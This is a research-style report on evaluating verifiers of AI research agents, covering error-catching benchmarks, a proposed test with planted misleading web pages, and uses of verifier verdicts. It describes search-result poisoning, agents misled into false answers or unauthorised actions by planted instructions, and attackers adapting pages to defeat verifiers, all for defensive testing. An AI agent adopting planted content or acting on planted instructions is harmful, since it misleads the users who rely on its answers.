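Verifiers do far better in tests on finished research papers. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested how well models find errors in economics papers that evaluate a policy, such as a tax or a subsidy. The two economists had used AI to generate 1,000 such papers between January and April 2026, and couldn't afford to have experts review them all. They wrote a catalogue of possible errors, the CRED codebook, and built a benchmark from it. The main measure is recall on papers with one planted error.

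The first reasoning models, from about eighteen months before the study, found around 30% of the planted errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol became the first to find 99%. The lowest price for finding half of the errors with a verifier fell about 90-fold in a year.

This benchmark differs from REFLECT in several ways:

| | REFLECT | CRED |
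|---|---|---|
| Material | Traces and reports of research agents | Finished economics papers |
| A success | The original gets a higher score than the edited version | The verifier reports the error |
| Best result | 45.7% to 54.5% for whole traces and reports | 99% for single errors |
| Newest leading model | GPT-5.3-Codex | Codex 5.6 Sol |

Newer models explain only part of the gap. CRED's best models already found about 83% of the errors in February 2026, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, released that month, recognised only 24% to 33% of REFLECT's faults when it judged whole traces and reports. This suggests the tasks differ a lot. A judge that notices a wrong citation but still gives the report 4 out of 5 fails in REFLECT, but would get credit in CRED for reporting the error. A finished paper also contains a connected argument, while the decisive sentence in a trace may be somewhere in pages of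 search results.

REFLECT does not establish that current verifiers miss half of all faults, nor does CRED establish that they would find 99% of the faults in a trace. Asking Codex 5.6 Sol or a later model to list the errors in REFLECT's traces would resolve much of the uncertainty.

CRED's 99% also applies only to papers with a single error. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that recall fell when a paper contained more than one error. That matters for research agents, because the failed runs that Wan and colleagues studied contained about 12 mistakes each. The verifiers' confidence scores were also too unreliable to use for deciding which papers a person could skip.

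A medical study found similarly high recall. According to GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report on the preprint, a team led by Ruslan Rust at the University of Southern California reused a study from 2008. In that study, 607 reviewers found 27% of the methodological errors planted in three papers on clinical trials. Of the 15 language models Rust's team tested, Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors, GPT-6.1 Sol found 94%, and the weakest found more than half.

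The researchers acknowledge that the comparison with people is unfair. Nobody had asked the reviewers to list every error, so they could stop after finding one fatal flaw. The models might also have seen discussions of a study from 2008 during training. Such exposure can't fully explain the results, because recall was as high as 99% in a further test on 58 trials published in 2026.

### Why planted faults say little about false alarms

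Recall is easy to measure with a planted fault because the tester knows what the verifier should find. Precision is harder to measure because other problems the verifier reports may be real mistakes that were already in the trace. If it reports the planted fault and five other problems, someone has to check each of the five.

Suppose two verifiers each read 100 papers and find 99 of the 100 planted errors. The first reports 120 problems, of which 110 are real, so its precision is 92%. The second reports 1,000, of which 150 are real, so its precision is 15%. Both have 99% recall on the planted errors, but few people would keep reading the second verifier's reports.

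Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott therefore measured precision separately, by having an expert judge the findings. They used Codex 5.5 high, which had the best recall when they selected it. The 99% recall came from a different model, Codex 5.6 Sol. We can't assume that it is equally precise, because it could have gained recall by reporting more doubtful problems.

A benchmark can measure false alarms directly if it also includes sound cases that look faulty. Help Net Security's *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test* (2026) describes such a benchmark for computer code. Many of its samples come in two versions that differ by a small change and both look dangerous, but an attacker can exploit only one. Other samples look vulnerable on their own but are protected by something elsewhere in the system. The models judged each sample in a single pass, and false positives were a common problem.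 The false positive rate in ordinary code is probably lower, because Amazon's cloud division AWS, which built the test, left out samples that models classified easily.

The same design would suit research traces. A sound trace could contain a claim that looks unsupported at step 4 but has its evidence on a page opened at step 9. A verifier that judged the claim without reading that far could wrongly reject the trace. REFLECT already has an original for every edited run, so it could be used to test verifiers on the originals too. The originals would first need a more thorough check, since a verifier that rejects one may have found a real error.

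### When the labels are wrong

Huang and colleagues tested whether PhD-level specialists could produce a reliable answer key for claims in research reports. Each specialist proposed six questions in a field where they had published, then chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident about. A quarter of the claims they labelled were hidden test claims, and they judged only 60.8% of these correctly. They knew that such tests existed and that their full payment depended on passing them.

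The planted errors included false or misattributed sources, misread evidence, reversed cause and effect, and overgeneralized results. A perfect verifier would have scored about 61% on the claims containing these errors if it had been graded against the experts' labels.

Huang and colleagues therefore let verifiers challenge the labels, in a procedure they call Audit-then-Score. Each label comes with a written justification. A verifier whose verdict differs from the label must submit that verdict with evidence, and an auditor compares the two arguments. If the verifier's argument is stronger, the label changes. The researchers score the verifier only after these corrections.

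On the plant question, an expert might have labelled "production began in 2014" as supported, citing the trade blog. A verifier that found the company's report would submit it as evidence for 2016. The auditor would then change the label, and the verifier's verdict would count as correct rather than as a mistake.

In the experiment, the experts audited three verifiers in turn, each generally stronger than the last. Their accuracy on the hidden claims reached 80.4% after the first audit, 85.3% after the second and 90.9% after the third. The paper gives the decisions as percentages. They fit the following counts for the 143 hidden claims, and the total of 115 right answers after the audit matches the first round:

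| Expert before the audit | Verifier | Expert right afterwards | Expert wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 19 | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | 32 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 16 |

The experts adopted the verifier's verdict in 32 of the 40 cases where it was right and they had been wrong, but in only 4 of the 23 cases where it was wrong and they had been right, so they weren't simply deferring to it. The last row contains the errors that this procedure can't easily catch, because when the expert and the verifier make the same mistake, there is no disagreement to audit. A later verifier corrected some of these errors, but only because it disagreed with the shared verdict.

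The resulting benchmark, DeepFact-Bench, has 944 claims from 20 reports and took more than 400 hours of expert work. Nearly two thirds of the experts' effort on the test claims went into the first round of labels, so the audits took comparatively little. Checking a quarter of the disagreements would have left accuracy at 76.2% after three rounds, while checking three quarters would have brought it to 89.5%, almost as high as with all of them checked.

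The paper reports precision and recall with "supported" as the positive class. Together with the accuracies, those figures imply that about 61% of the test claims were supported, which makes it possible to convert them into approximate rates of misses and false alarms:

| Verifier | Model | Unsupported claims accepted | Supported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | GPT-4.1 | 20% | 59% |
| GPT-Researcher | GPT-4.1 | 78% | 1% |
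| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-4.1 | 24% | 12% |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-5 | 20% | 8% |

SAFE checks claims against search snippets and rejects most that it can't confirm there. GPT-Researcher, a general research agent, accepts almost any claim if it finds pages on the same topic. DeepFact-Eval asks follow-up questions about each document, which helps it avoid both extremes. About half of the unsupported claims contained planted errors, so these rates cover both planted and natural errors.

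DeepFact-Eval may have an advantage on this benchmark, because it was the challenger in the second and third audit rounds. When an expert accepted one of its arguments, the label changed to match its verdict. Huang and colleagues recognise that repeated updates can adapt the benchmark to the verifiers' reasoning or search habits, and they plan a new expert review once changes affect more than 5% of the labels. The study used GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, so it predates every 2026 model named above.

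Wrong labels affect older benchmarks too. On SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, DeepFact-Eval agreed with 84.6% of the labels. After the researchers examined the disagreements, they estimated its accuracy at 94.7%. On another collection, the same kind of review raised the figure from 82.0% to 93.0%. These estimates are probably too high, because reviewing only the disagreements misses cases where the verifier agreed with a wrong label.

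An unrelated paper also called *Verifying the Verifiers* found ambiguous or incorrect labels in about 16% of the examples it examined from 14 fact-checking benchmarks, enough to change the models' ranking substantially. AWS moves samples that remain disputed into an unscored part of its benchmark and aims to keep contested labels below 3% of the rest. This takes less work than DeepFact's audits, but disputed cases are often the hardest, so scores on the remaining cases may overstate how well a verifier handles difficult claims.

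## Testing a verifier against misleading sources

A tester who plants a misleading page in an agent's search results already knows the right answer, the wrong answer that the page supports, and which page is misleading, so specialists don't need to label the outcome. If the agent gives the wrong answer, a verifier that reads the trace should reject it.

Existing tests either plant misleading pages or score a verifier, but none does both. SafeSearch, SearchGEO and the lazy grounding experiments planted pages but scored only the agents. REFLECT scored judges, but on faults that a model had written into finished traces. *ARE* (2025), which describes a system for building agent tests, checked its own verifier with similar edits and cautions that edited traces don't necessarily resemble real runs. By contrast, an agent that believes a planted page makes its own mistake and carries it through the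 rest of the run.

Searches of arXiv turned up no study that scores verifiers on traces of agents misled by planted sources, though one may exist elsewhere. Luo and colleagues list nine security benchmarks relevant to research agents, all of which test agents or ranking systems. The test described here is therefore a proposal, but most of its parts already exist.

### The closest existing experiment

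In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing a verifier against misleading sources. They wrote one false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks, confirmed by hand that it was false, and had a model generate 5,933 documents supporting these conclusions. None of their six agent setups reached the false conclusion without a planted document, but an average of 54.7% of the reports endorsed it when one was planted.

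A second agent then checked each report claim by claim and corrected it. This agent ran on the same model as the first, and its searches could still return the planted documents. In the agent framework DeerFlow, 60% to 76% of reports adopted the false conclusion before checking, depending on the model, and 20% to 58% did afterward. With Intern-S1-Pro, the rate fell only from 76% to 58%, so the second agent corrected about a quarter of the affected reports.

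The second agent worked from the report rather than the trace, and it rewrote the report without giving a verdict. The adoption rates also don't show how often it made a sound conclusion worse.

In the same study, five models with search tools classified every planted document as misleading when they examined it on its own. This perfect score was guaranteed, because the researchers had kept only the documents that all five models classified this way. A tester should therefore not use the verifiers under test to select the planted pages.

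Two other studies test verifiers on other kinds of planted material. Some of the traces that Sheshanarayana and Goli used contain planted instructions, and the verifier has to decide whether the agent carried out an unauthorised action. Such an action is visible in a complete trace, unlike a false date, which looks like any other date. *GPE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mixes false evidence into the material for checking a single claim, but involves no agent or trace. More often, researchers leave the problem out. *VEX-Bench* (2026), for example, explicitly assumes that nobody has manipulated its fact-checking agent's search results.

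### Two runs for each question

The test needs questions with one known and stable answer. Shi and colleagues left topics such as shopping and travel out of their benchmark because prices and web addresses change too quickly, and the same rule would suit this test. For each question, the tester chooses a wrong answer and prepares a page that supports it. The agent then answers the question twice under otherwise identical conditions, once with ordinary search results and once with the planted page among them.

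The clean run provides sound answers for measuring the verifier's false alarms. It also shows whether the agent would have made the mistake without the planted page. If the agent answers 2014 to the plant question in both runs, the planted page may not have caused the error.

The tester next sorts the runs. Suppose the planted page says that production began in 2014, while the right answer is 2016:

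| Group | Planted text in the trace? | Agent's answer | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexposed | No | 2016 | Accept |
| Exposed but resisted | Yes | 2016 | Accept |
| Adopted | Yes | 2014 | Reject |
| Otherwise wrong | Either | 2011, for example | Reject, but score separately |

An agent is exposed to planted text when that text reaches it, as a snippet or a full page. Planting a page does not ensure exposure. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, the study behind the HAE-GEO benchmark, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each agent 120 shopping questions, with pages about invented brands in the collection. Their percentages imply that a typical agent saw an invented brand in only about half of its runs. Counting the other half as successful resistance would overstate how well the agent resists misleading text and hide how the verifier behaves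 when a suspicious page is present.

The last group is needed because a planted page can cause an error other than the intended one. In the lazy grounding experiments, one agent used a planted molecular weight as a clue and arrived at the wrong catalogue number. A verifier should reject that answer too, but grouping it with planted answers would make it hard to measure how well the verifier handles those.

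Bi and colleagues use "adoption" more broadly than the table does. They say an agent has adopted a fake brand once it treats the brand as a candidate at any point before the final answer. In the proposed test, an agent that considers 2014 halfway through and then answers 2016 counts as having resisted. Such runs are worth marking because a strict verifier might reject a sound answer over a mistake the agent had already corrected.

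A long report can mention or refute a false conclusion without adopting it, so testers need a rule for what counts as adoption. Zhu and colleagues count a report as adopting the conclusion only if it endorses the conclusion as its own. A model can apply this rule reliably, since their judge model agreed with the human labels on 99.7% of 300 reports.

### Freezing the traces

Every verifier should judge the same runs, because agents behave differently each time. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the share of BrowseComp+ runs in which Tongyi DeepResearch gave the planted answer had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points over three rounds. If two verifiers each judged fresh runs, a large difference between their results could come entirely from the agent. The tester should therefore save each trace once, with the full text and retrieval date of every page, and give every verifier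 a copy.

The saved copy, file names and web addresses must not reveal which pages the tester planted. Bi and colleagues keep this information in a separate record that the tested model never receives.

They also use two judges, one that is told which brands are fake and scores how the agent handled them, and one that isn't told and scores the quality of the answer. Similarly, in the proposed test, whoever sorts the runs and reads the verifier's explanations has to know the planted answer, but the verifier should not be told that any page is planted.

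### Three search conditions

| Condition | What the verifier can use | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Trace alone | The question, trace and answer | Whether the trace gives the error away |
| Clean search | The same, plus searches that never return the planted page | How much independent evidence helps |
| Contaminated search | The same, plus searches that can return the planted page | Whether the verifier falls for the page as the agent did |

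*SearchAtlas* (2026) contains a prompt that would suit the first condition. The judge must predict whether the answer is correct from the trace alone, without using its own knowledge or trying to solve the question. It must choose "correct" or "incorrect" and express any doubt as a confidence score. For misleading sources, "unverified" should be a third option, since a trace like the one from the altered plant run contains nothing that contradicts the wrong answer.

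In the clean condition, the verifier may try to open an address that it finds in the trace. If the planted page's address doesn't load, the verifier can tell that the page was planted without checking any facts. The test software should therefore return the saved copy when the verifier opens the address directly, but leave the page out of the search results. The verifier could still notice that a search for the page's exact title finds nothing, so this condition will always be somewhat too easy.

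Clean results can also be wrong or incomplete. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) describes a system for investigating cyberattacks that checks each tool's output against evidence the tool can't influence. The system recovered most of the accuracy lost to a corrupted tool, but when the independent evidence was noisy, the system inherited its errors. For the proposed test, someone should check by hand, on a sample of questions, whether the clean search returns a page with the right answer, because it would be unfair to penalize the verifier for missing a page that the search doesn't return.

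The contaminated condition is most realistic when the agent and the verifier share a search engine. The same rule should determine the planted page's rank in both models' searches. A tester can also keep the question fixed and gradually add planted pages, as GPE does with the share of false evidence, to find how many it takes to mislead the verifier.

### What to measure

The rejection rate is the share of adopted runs that the verifier rejects, which is its recall on misled runs. "Unverified" verdicts need a separate count, because a service might withhold those answers or deliver them with a warning.

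An evaluation should calculate the false alarm rate separately for unexposed and resisted runs. If a verifier rejects 10% of the unexposed runs and 50% of the resisted ones, it is reacting to the presence of a dubious page, even when the agent read that page and correctly ignored it. It would also reject many adopted runs because the page was present, rather than because the agent relied on it.

The endorsement rate is the share of runs in which the verifier's written assessment gives the planted answer as correct. This differs from acceptance, because a verifier can reject an answer for a missing citation and still give 2014 as the year production began. The rate also matters for resisted runs, because a verifier with contaminated search could find the planted page, treat 2014 as correct and reject the agent's correct answer of 2016.

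The last measure is how often the verifier identifies the faulty source. A verifier that rejects a misled run because the answer is too short has reached the right verdict by luck. If the planted page is true but answers a different question, the verifier must identify that mismatch, and calling the page false counts as a failure.

### An example with 400 questions

Suppose an agent answers 400 questions with planted pages in its search results and adopts the wrong answer in 20% of them, which gives 80 misled runs. Another 120 runs are exposed but resisted, 140 are unexposed with a right answer, and 60 are otherwise wrong. A verifier with contaminated search produces these invented results:

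| Measure | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted runs rejected | 48 of 80 | 60% | 49% to 70% |
| Planted answer endorsed in adopted runs | 24 of 80 | 30% | 21% to 41% |
| Faulty source named in adopted runs | 36 of 80 | 45% | 35% to 56% |
| False alarms, resisted runs | 24 of 120 | 20% | 14% to 28% |
| False alarms, unexposed runs | 14 of 140 | 10% | 6% to 16% |

The intervals use Wilson's formula. For an observed rate $p$ in $n$ runs,

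$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $n = 80$, the limits are 49% and 70%, so we can't tell from 400 questions whether this verifier catches half of the misled runs or more than two thirds. Narrowing the interval to about five points on either side would require roughly 370 misled runs, or 1,850 questions.

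An agent that is harder to mislead produces fewer misled runs, which makes the verifier's rejection rate harder to estimate. If the agent adopts the false claim on 5% of 400 questions, there are only 20 misled runs, and if the verifier rejects 12 of them, the interval for its rejection rate is 39% to 78%. Bi and colleagues had the same problem when they examined how often agents recover after adopting a false claim and then finding independent evidence. Only 23 of 3,600 runs with a cautionary prompt qualified, and only three of those involved the most persuasive pages. The agent recovered in two of those three, which gives an interval of 21% to 94%.

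Frozen traces make comparisons between verifiers more precise. Suppose a second verifier rejects 56 of the same 80 runs. The two intervals overlap, but the tester can look at the runs on which the verifiers disagree. If the second alone rejects ten and the first alone rejects two, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 4% of the time. If the second alone rejected 18 and the first alone rejected ten, the difference would still be eight runs, but a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 18% of the time.

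The log of the verifier's searches can show why it failed. Suppose its searches returned the planted page in 60 of the 80 misled runs, and it failed to reject 28 of those 60 and 4 of the other 20. In the earlier formula for shared search results, $o$ is then 0.75, $a$ is 0.47 and $b$ is 0.20, which give the overall failure rate of 40%. Most of the failures occur when the page comes back, so a separate search index looks promising. The questions for which the page comes back may also be harder for other reasons, which the tester could check in the clean condition.

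### Making the planted pages a fair test

A verifier could score well by rejecting every answer that relies on an unfamiliar website. The test must include some planted pages that are true and helpful to detect this. The same model can write two versions of a page with the same layout and publisher, one giving the date as 2014 and the other as 2016. If the verifier rejects 60% of the answers that rest on the false version and 45% of those that rest on the true one, it is mostly reacting to something other than the date.

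Some of the true pages should contradict what models learned in training. In *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026), the judge phi4 accepted 99% of true new facts when a source came with them, but only 30% of legitimate updates to older facts. A smaller judge, Llama 3.2, accepted 65% of the new facts and 40% of the updates. Both judges' instructions stated that any source provided was correct. A judge like this would score well in a test where every planted page contradicts a familiar fact, but it would reject many correct answers about facts that have changed.

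Planted pages often carry signs of how they were made. Zhu and colleagues compared four candidate models for writing their documents. One switched languages in the middle of a document, another gave English names to the institutions in a Chinese task, and a third added an unrequested author. Chen and colleagues had people review all 264 of their attack files to remove recurring phrases and similar clues, and repeated part of the test with pages that Claude had rewritten. Planted pages might also stand out if they always come with their full text, since about 30% of the ordinary results that Chen and colleagues stored had only a snippet because of paywalls and blocks on automated access.

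A simple check is to show another model planted and ordinary pages, without the question, and ask which are planted. If that model does much better than chance, the verifiers can probably tell the pages apart too. Editing a few facts in a real article, which is one of GPE's methods, should leave fewer signs than writing a page from scratch.

The planted pages should stay off the public web. In March 2026 a televised consumer investigation invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread fake reviews of it online, and several chatbots then recommended it. Real shoppers could have found those reviews too. Zhang and colleagues kept even their true pages offline because search engines might index them and spoil later tests. Bi and colleagues also keep a separate search cache for each condition so that planted pages don't leak into the clean runs.

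### Unfamiliar kinds of source and several agents

Developers who know which misleading pages a test contains can tune a verifier to catch them. The tester should therefore hold back entire kinds of misleading source, not just new examples of kinds the developers have seen. For example, developers could build the verifier using low-quality pages and forged authority, and the tester could then test it on citation chains and accurate pages about a different question.

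A filter that detects one kind of misleading text can miss most of another. The filter RAGDefender had a reported detection accuracy of 94% on passages that attackers had optimised for retrieval, which tend to read as gibberish. In *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026) tested it on fluent false evidence written by a language model, and RAGDefender detected only 27% to 38% of that evidence. The two tests used different data, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the drop is still large enough to matter. The researchers' own filter, which they designed for fluent false evidence, detected 70% to 86% of it.

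The traces should come from several agents, since agents differ in how they encounter misleading pages. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, seldom opened the planted pages in the lazy grounding experiments, so a verifier tested only on its traces would rarely be tested on cases where an agent read such a page in full. Traces also differ in what they record. Bi and colleagues couldn't tell whether GPT-5.6 Sol had provisionally believed a false claim, because its traces contained tool calls and final answers but no intermediate reasoning.

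The timing of exposure also matters. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, 40.5% of reports adopted the false conclusion when the documents entered before the research began, compared with 85.5% when they entered just before the agent wrote its report. In the second case, the trace contains little later research that could contradict the documents. A good test would include both early and late exposure and report the results separately.

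Using several agents and repeated runs produces more misled traces, but the extra traces add less information than their number suggests. If the same page misleads three agents, the verifier's three verdicts are likely to be right or wrong together. Zhang and colleagues accounted for this by drawing 100,000 random samples of their 100 questions, with repeats allowed, and keeping all six runs of each drawn question together. The spread of the results across these samples gives the confidence interval. The proposed test should likewise keep the verdicts on each question's runs together.

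### What simulated search leaves out

A simulation can measure what happens after a misleading page reaches the agent, but it can't show how often a real search engine would return that page. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker's page ranks well and route the agent's first search to a results list that contains it. Zhang and colleagues use a similarity ranking, which favours pages written to fit the question. A commercial engine uses many other signals and might never show those pages.

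A misleading document's exact rank in the results seems to matter less than whether it appears at all. Adoption stayed between 64.5% and 66.2% whether Zhu and colleagues put misleading documents at the front of the results, spread them out or put them at the back.

A simulated page also has no reputation or history. A careful verifier might look for the website's owner or an archived copy, find neither, and reject the page. A real misleading page could be years old and sit on a respected site, so these rejections would make the verifier look better than it is. The tester can reduce this effect by inventing archived copies, publication dates and links from other sites for both the true and the false planted pages.

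Luo and colleagues call for frozen copies of part of the web, with interchangeable ranking systems and a standard way to insert planted pages. Different groups could then repeat the same test and vary the ranking. But copyright is an obstacle. Bi and colleagues collected 72,039 ordinary pages but released only some of them, because many websites forbid copying. A public set of frozen traces with full page texts would face the same restriction.

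Commercial agents are harder to include because outsiders can't alter their search results. None of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed ran a complete poisoning test on a commercial research product. Zhu and colleagues partially worked around this for Gemini Deep Research by supplying misleading documents through its interface for local sources while leaving its web search on. The agent adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one misleading document and 54% when given three. These rates might not apply to web search, since an agent may give more weight to a file from the user than to a page it finds itself.

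### What result would justify relying on a verifier

The developers should choose a passing mark before testing the verifier with contaminated search and the kinds of source held back from development. The verifier passes if the lower end of the confidence interval for its rejection rate meets that mark. Suppose the developers want to be confident that it rejects at least 80% of misled runs. With 80 such runs, it would have to reject at least 72 (90%), far more than the 48 it rejected in the example.

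A verifier with a good average rejection rate can still miss nearly every run misled by one kind of source. Splitting 80 misled runs across six kinds of source leaves about 13 for each. Even if the verifier rejected all 13, the lower confidence limit on its rejection rate for that kind would be only 77%, so a claim about each kind needs a much larger test.

False alarms need a limit too, because misled answers are probably much rarer in ordinary use than in the test, which lowers the verifier's precision. If 2% of a service's answers were misled and the rest were right, a false alarm rate of 10% would make nearly nine in ten of the example verifier's rejections mistaken. *E-valuator* (2025) controls a verifier's false alarm rate with sequential hypothesis testing, which updates a statistical test as new steps arrive. Developers would still have to check that a limit set using ordinary runs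 also holds when a misleading page is present.

The verifier should also outperform a simple rule, such as rejecting every answer that rests on a single page. On the altered plant run, that rule would reject the wrong answer without a model reading the trace. If a verifier does no better than the rule across the whole test, the extra computation it requires is hard to justify.

Even a clear pass shows only that the verifier can handle attackers who haven't adapted to it. Luo and colleagues found almost no tests in which the attacker knew the defence and designed pages to defeat it. An attacker who knows that a verifier looks for two independent sources can write two pages that support the same wrong answer. Testers could run a second round in which the people who write the planted pages have access to the verifier, and count how many attempts those writers need to get a wrong answer accepted.

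How much to rely on a verifier can depend on which of the three conditions it passes. A verifier that passes with contaminated search can reasonably share the agent's search engine. If it passes only with clean search, it needs a source that is unlikely to contain the misleading page, such as an official register. If it passes from the trace alone, it does not need new searches for the kinds of source in the test, though it would still miss a false page that looks entirely ordinary.

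## What is done with the verdict

A service can send a rejected answer back to the agent, choose an answer from another run, or pass the case to a person. Developers can also train the agent on the verifier's scores. A false alarm leads to some extra searches if the agent tries again, but a person who has to read the trace might spend half an hour on it. A verifier that suits one use may therefore be a poor choice for another.

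### Sending the answer back

Wan and colleagues connected DeepVerifier to the agent it checks. If the judge rejects an answer, the agent receives instructions for another attempt. The loop ends when the judge accepts an answer or the attempts run out. The feedback can include the correct answer if the verifier found it in the trace or through its own searches, so part of the agent's improvement may come from the verifier solving the task itself.

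With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, accuracy on GAIA's web tasks rose from about 52% to a peak of 63.5%, and was still above 62% after ten rounds. The peak represents roughly 11 more correct answers on 90 tasks. Tasks that mainly involved files or reasoning improved by less than 3 points, and GPT-4.1 gained at most 3.3 points on the web tasks.

On two harder search benchmarks, accuracy with Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed as follows (in percent):

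| Feedback rounds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBench-DeepSearch | 41 | 42 | 47 | 41 | 45 | 43 | 42 | 44 |
| BrowseComp | 5 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The drop from 47% to 41% in a single round suggests that much of the movement on XBench is noise. The best round is also known only in hindsight, so the figures after ten rounds are a fairer measure of the gain.

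Accuracy peaks early because the agent makes most of its corrections in the first rounds, while the verifier keeps rejecting some right answers and the agent replaces a few of those with wrong ones. The table below illustrates this for 100 answers, 52 of them right. It uses DeepVerifier's measured rejection rates of 71% for wrong answers and 21% for right ones, but the numbers of answers fixed and spoiled are invented.

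| Retry | Wrong answers rejected | Of these, fixed | Right answers rejected | Of these, spoiled | Total right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 10 | 11 | 3 | 59 |
| 2 | 19 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 60 |
| 3 | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 59 |

The verifier also accepts 14 of the 48 wrong answers at the first check. The agent never retries those, so even if it fixed every rejected answer, it could not get beyond 86%.

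Wan and colleagues recommend stopping after three or four rounds. More rounds would do little to correct an answer based on a misleading source, because the loop ends if the verifier accepts the same source. Feedback could even introduce an error. If the agent correctly answers 2016 but the verifier's search returns the blog that gives 2014, the verifier may reject the answer and suggest 2014 instead.

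### Choosing among several runs

An agent that sometimes fails may still find the right answer in one of several runs, and the verifier has to pick that run. Equal scores make this choice harder, as they did in REFLECT, where judges did worse when picking the original from a larger set of edited versions.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces ties by averaging all the scores a judge could give, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. An ordinary judge reports only the most likely score. Suppose a judge gives one run a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another run a 90% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 5. Both runs would normally score 4, but their weighted averages are 4.4 and 4.1, so the first run ranks higher.

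Kwok and colleagues then average the expected scores over several criteria and repeated evaluations. If $P_{ij}(s)$ is the probability that the judge gives to score $s$ on criterion $i$ in evaluation $j$, the expected score is

$$E_{ij} = \sum_{s} s\,P_{ij}(s),$$

and a run's full score is the mean of all the $E_{ij}$.

In one example, an agent had to speed up a database query without changing its results. Two runs produced faster queries, but only one had checked the results against the original database. An ordinary judge with a scale of 1 to 5 gave the runs equal scores in 88 of 100 evaluations and scored the correct run higher in the other 12. Using expected scores on the same scale ranked the correct run higher 69 times, and a 20-level scale raised this to 77. The 20-level scale ranked the wrong run higher 23 times, which the ordinary judge never did. It is still the better choice, because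 breaking the ordinary judge's ties at random would select the correct run only about 56 times.

Repeating the evaluation 16 times raised accuracy on pairs of coding runs from 74.7% to 77.4%. Repetition averages out random variation but doesn't remove a bias that affects every evaluation. For example, a verifier that accepts the trade blog as a reliable source will probably do so all 16 times.

Comparing every pair of runs is expensive, so Kwok and colleagues first compare each run with two others, then compare all runs with the $k$ leaders. For $N$ runs, this takes

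$$N + k(N-k) + \frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

comparisons. With 20 runs and three leaders, that is 74 instead of 190. In the first round, each run appears once in the first position and once in the second, which helps cancel any preference the judge has for one position.

On Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 83.1% of single runs. When the verifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose among five runs, the success rate rose to 86.5%. Perfect choices would have raised it to 92.1%, so the verifier achieved a little over a third of the possible gain. It achieved about a quarter on a set of software repairs, where the candidates came from three different models.

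The tests cover coding, robotics and medical records but not web research. A coding trace often contains an error message or test result that directly shows whether the work succeeded, but a research trace may contain only the page that misled the agent.

For search agents, the clearest new measurements come from Zhu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Marco DeepResearch*. Their agent has 8 billion parameters, which is small for such a system, and also serves as its own verifier. When a run gets stuck, the agent discards its history and starts again from the question. With verification switched on, it checks each candidate answer, may continue looking for others, and finally compares all the candidates. These are the accuracies in percent:

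| Benchmark | Trained agent | With restarts | With restarts and verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, 200 questions | 17.3 | 23.7 | 32.3 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 29.3 | 38.9 | 47.1 |
| GAIA, text only | 61.2 | 61.5 | 69.9 |
| xBench-DeepSearch | 75.0 | 72.0 | 82.0 |

Verification added 8.2 to 10 points beyond the restarts. Some of that gain may come from the extra searching for candidates rather than from better judgement between them. The comparison also leaves out the baseline of choosing the run in which the agent was most confident, which FineVerify, the verifier from Zhao and colleagues, only narrowly beat.

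Selection can't help if none of the runs contains the right answer. Wan and colleagues point out that the same failures tend to recur across runs, and runs that share a search engine can all find the same misleading page. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) adds that this method needs externally verifiable answers, which rules out questions about future events. It proposes using more computation earlier, while the agent is still considering several possible answers and their evidence.

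*STEC* (2026) keeps runs separate while they search, then combines their evidence by candidate answer before verification. For the plant question, the verifier would receive all the evidence for 2014 in one group and all the evidence for 2016 in another. A single run that found the company's report could then outweigh three runs that found the blog, provided the verifier counted the blog only once.

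### Stopping a run early

A verifier can also score a run after each step and stop it when the scores are poor. The simplest rule is to stop whenever the score falls below a fixed cut-off, but the longer a run is, the more likely this rule is to reject sound work by accident. *E-valuator* replaces the cut-off with a test that uses the whole sequence of scores.

The test compares two hypotheses, that the run will end in a right answer and that it will end in a wrong one. If $S_1,\ldots,S_t$ are the scores so far, the test calculates

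$$M_t = \frac{p_0(S_1,\ldots,S_t)}{p_1(S_1,\ldots,S_t)},$$

where $p_0$ describes the scores of unsuccessful runs and $p_1$ those of successful runs. A value of 5 means that the sequence is five times as likely to come from an unsuccessful run.

These distributions are unknown, so the method estimates the ratio from past runs with known outcomes. At each step, a simple classifier estimates the probability $g_t$ that a run with these scores will succeed. If $\pi$ is the share of past runs that succeeded, then

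$$M_t \approx \frac{1-g_t}{g_t}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

Suppose 60% of past runs succeeded and the classifier now gives a run a 40% chance. Then $M_t$ is $1.5 \times 1.5$, or 2.25.

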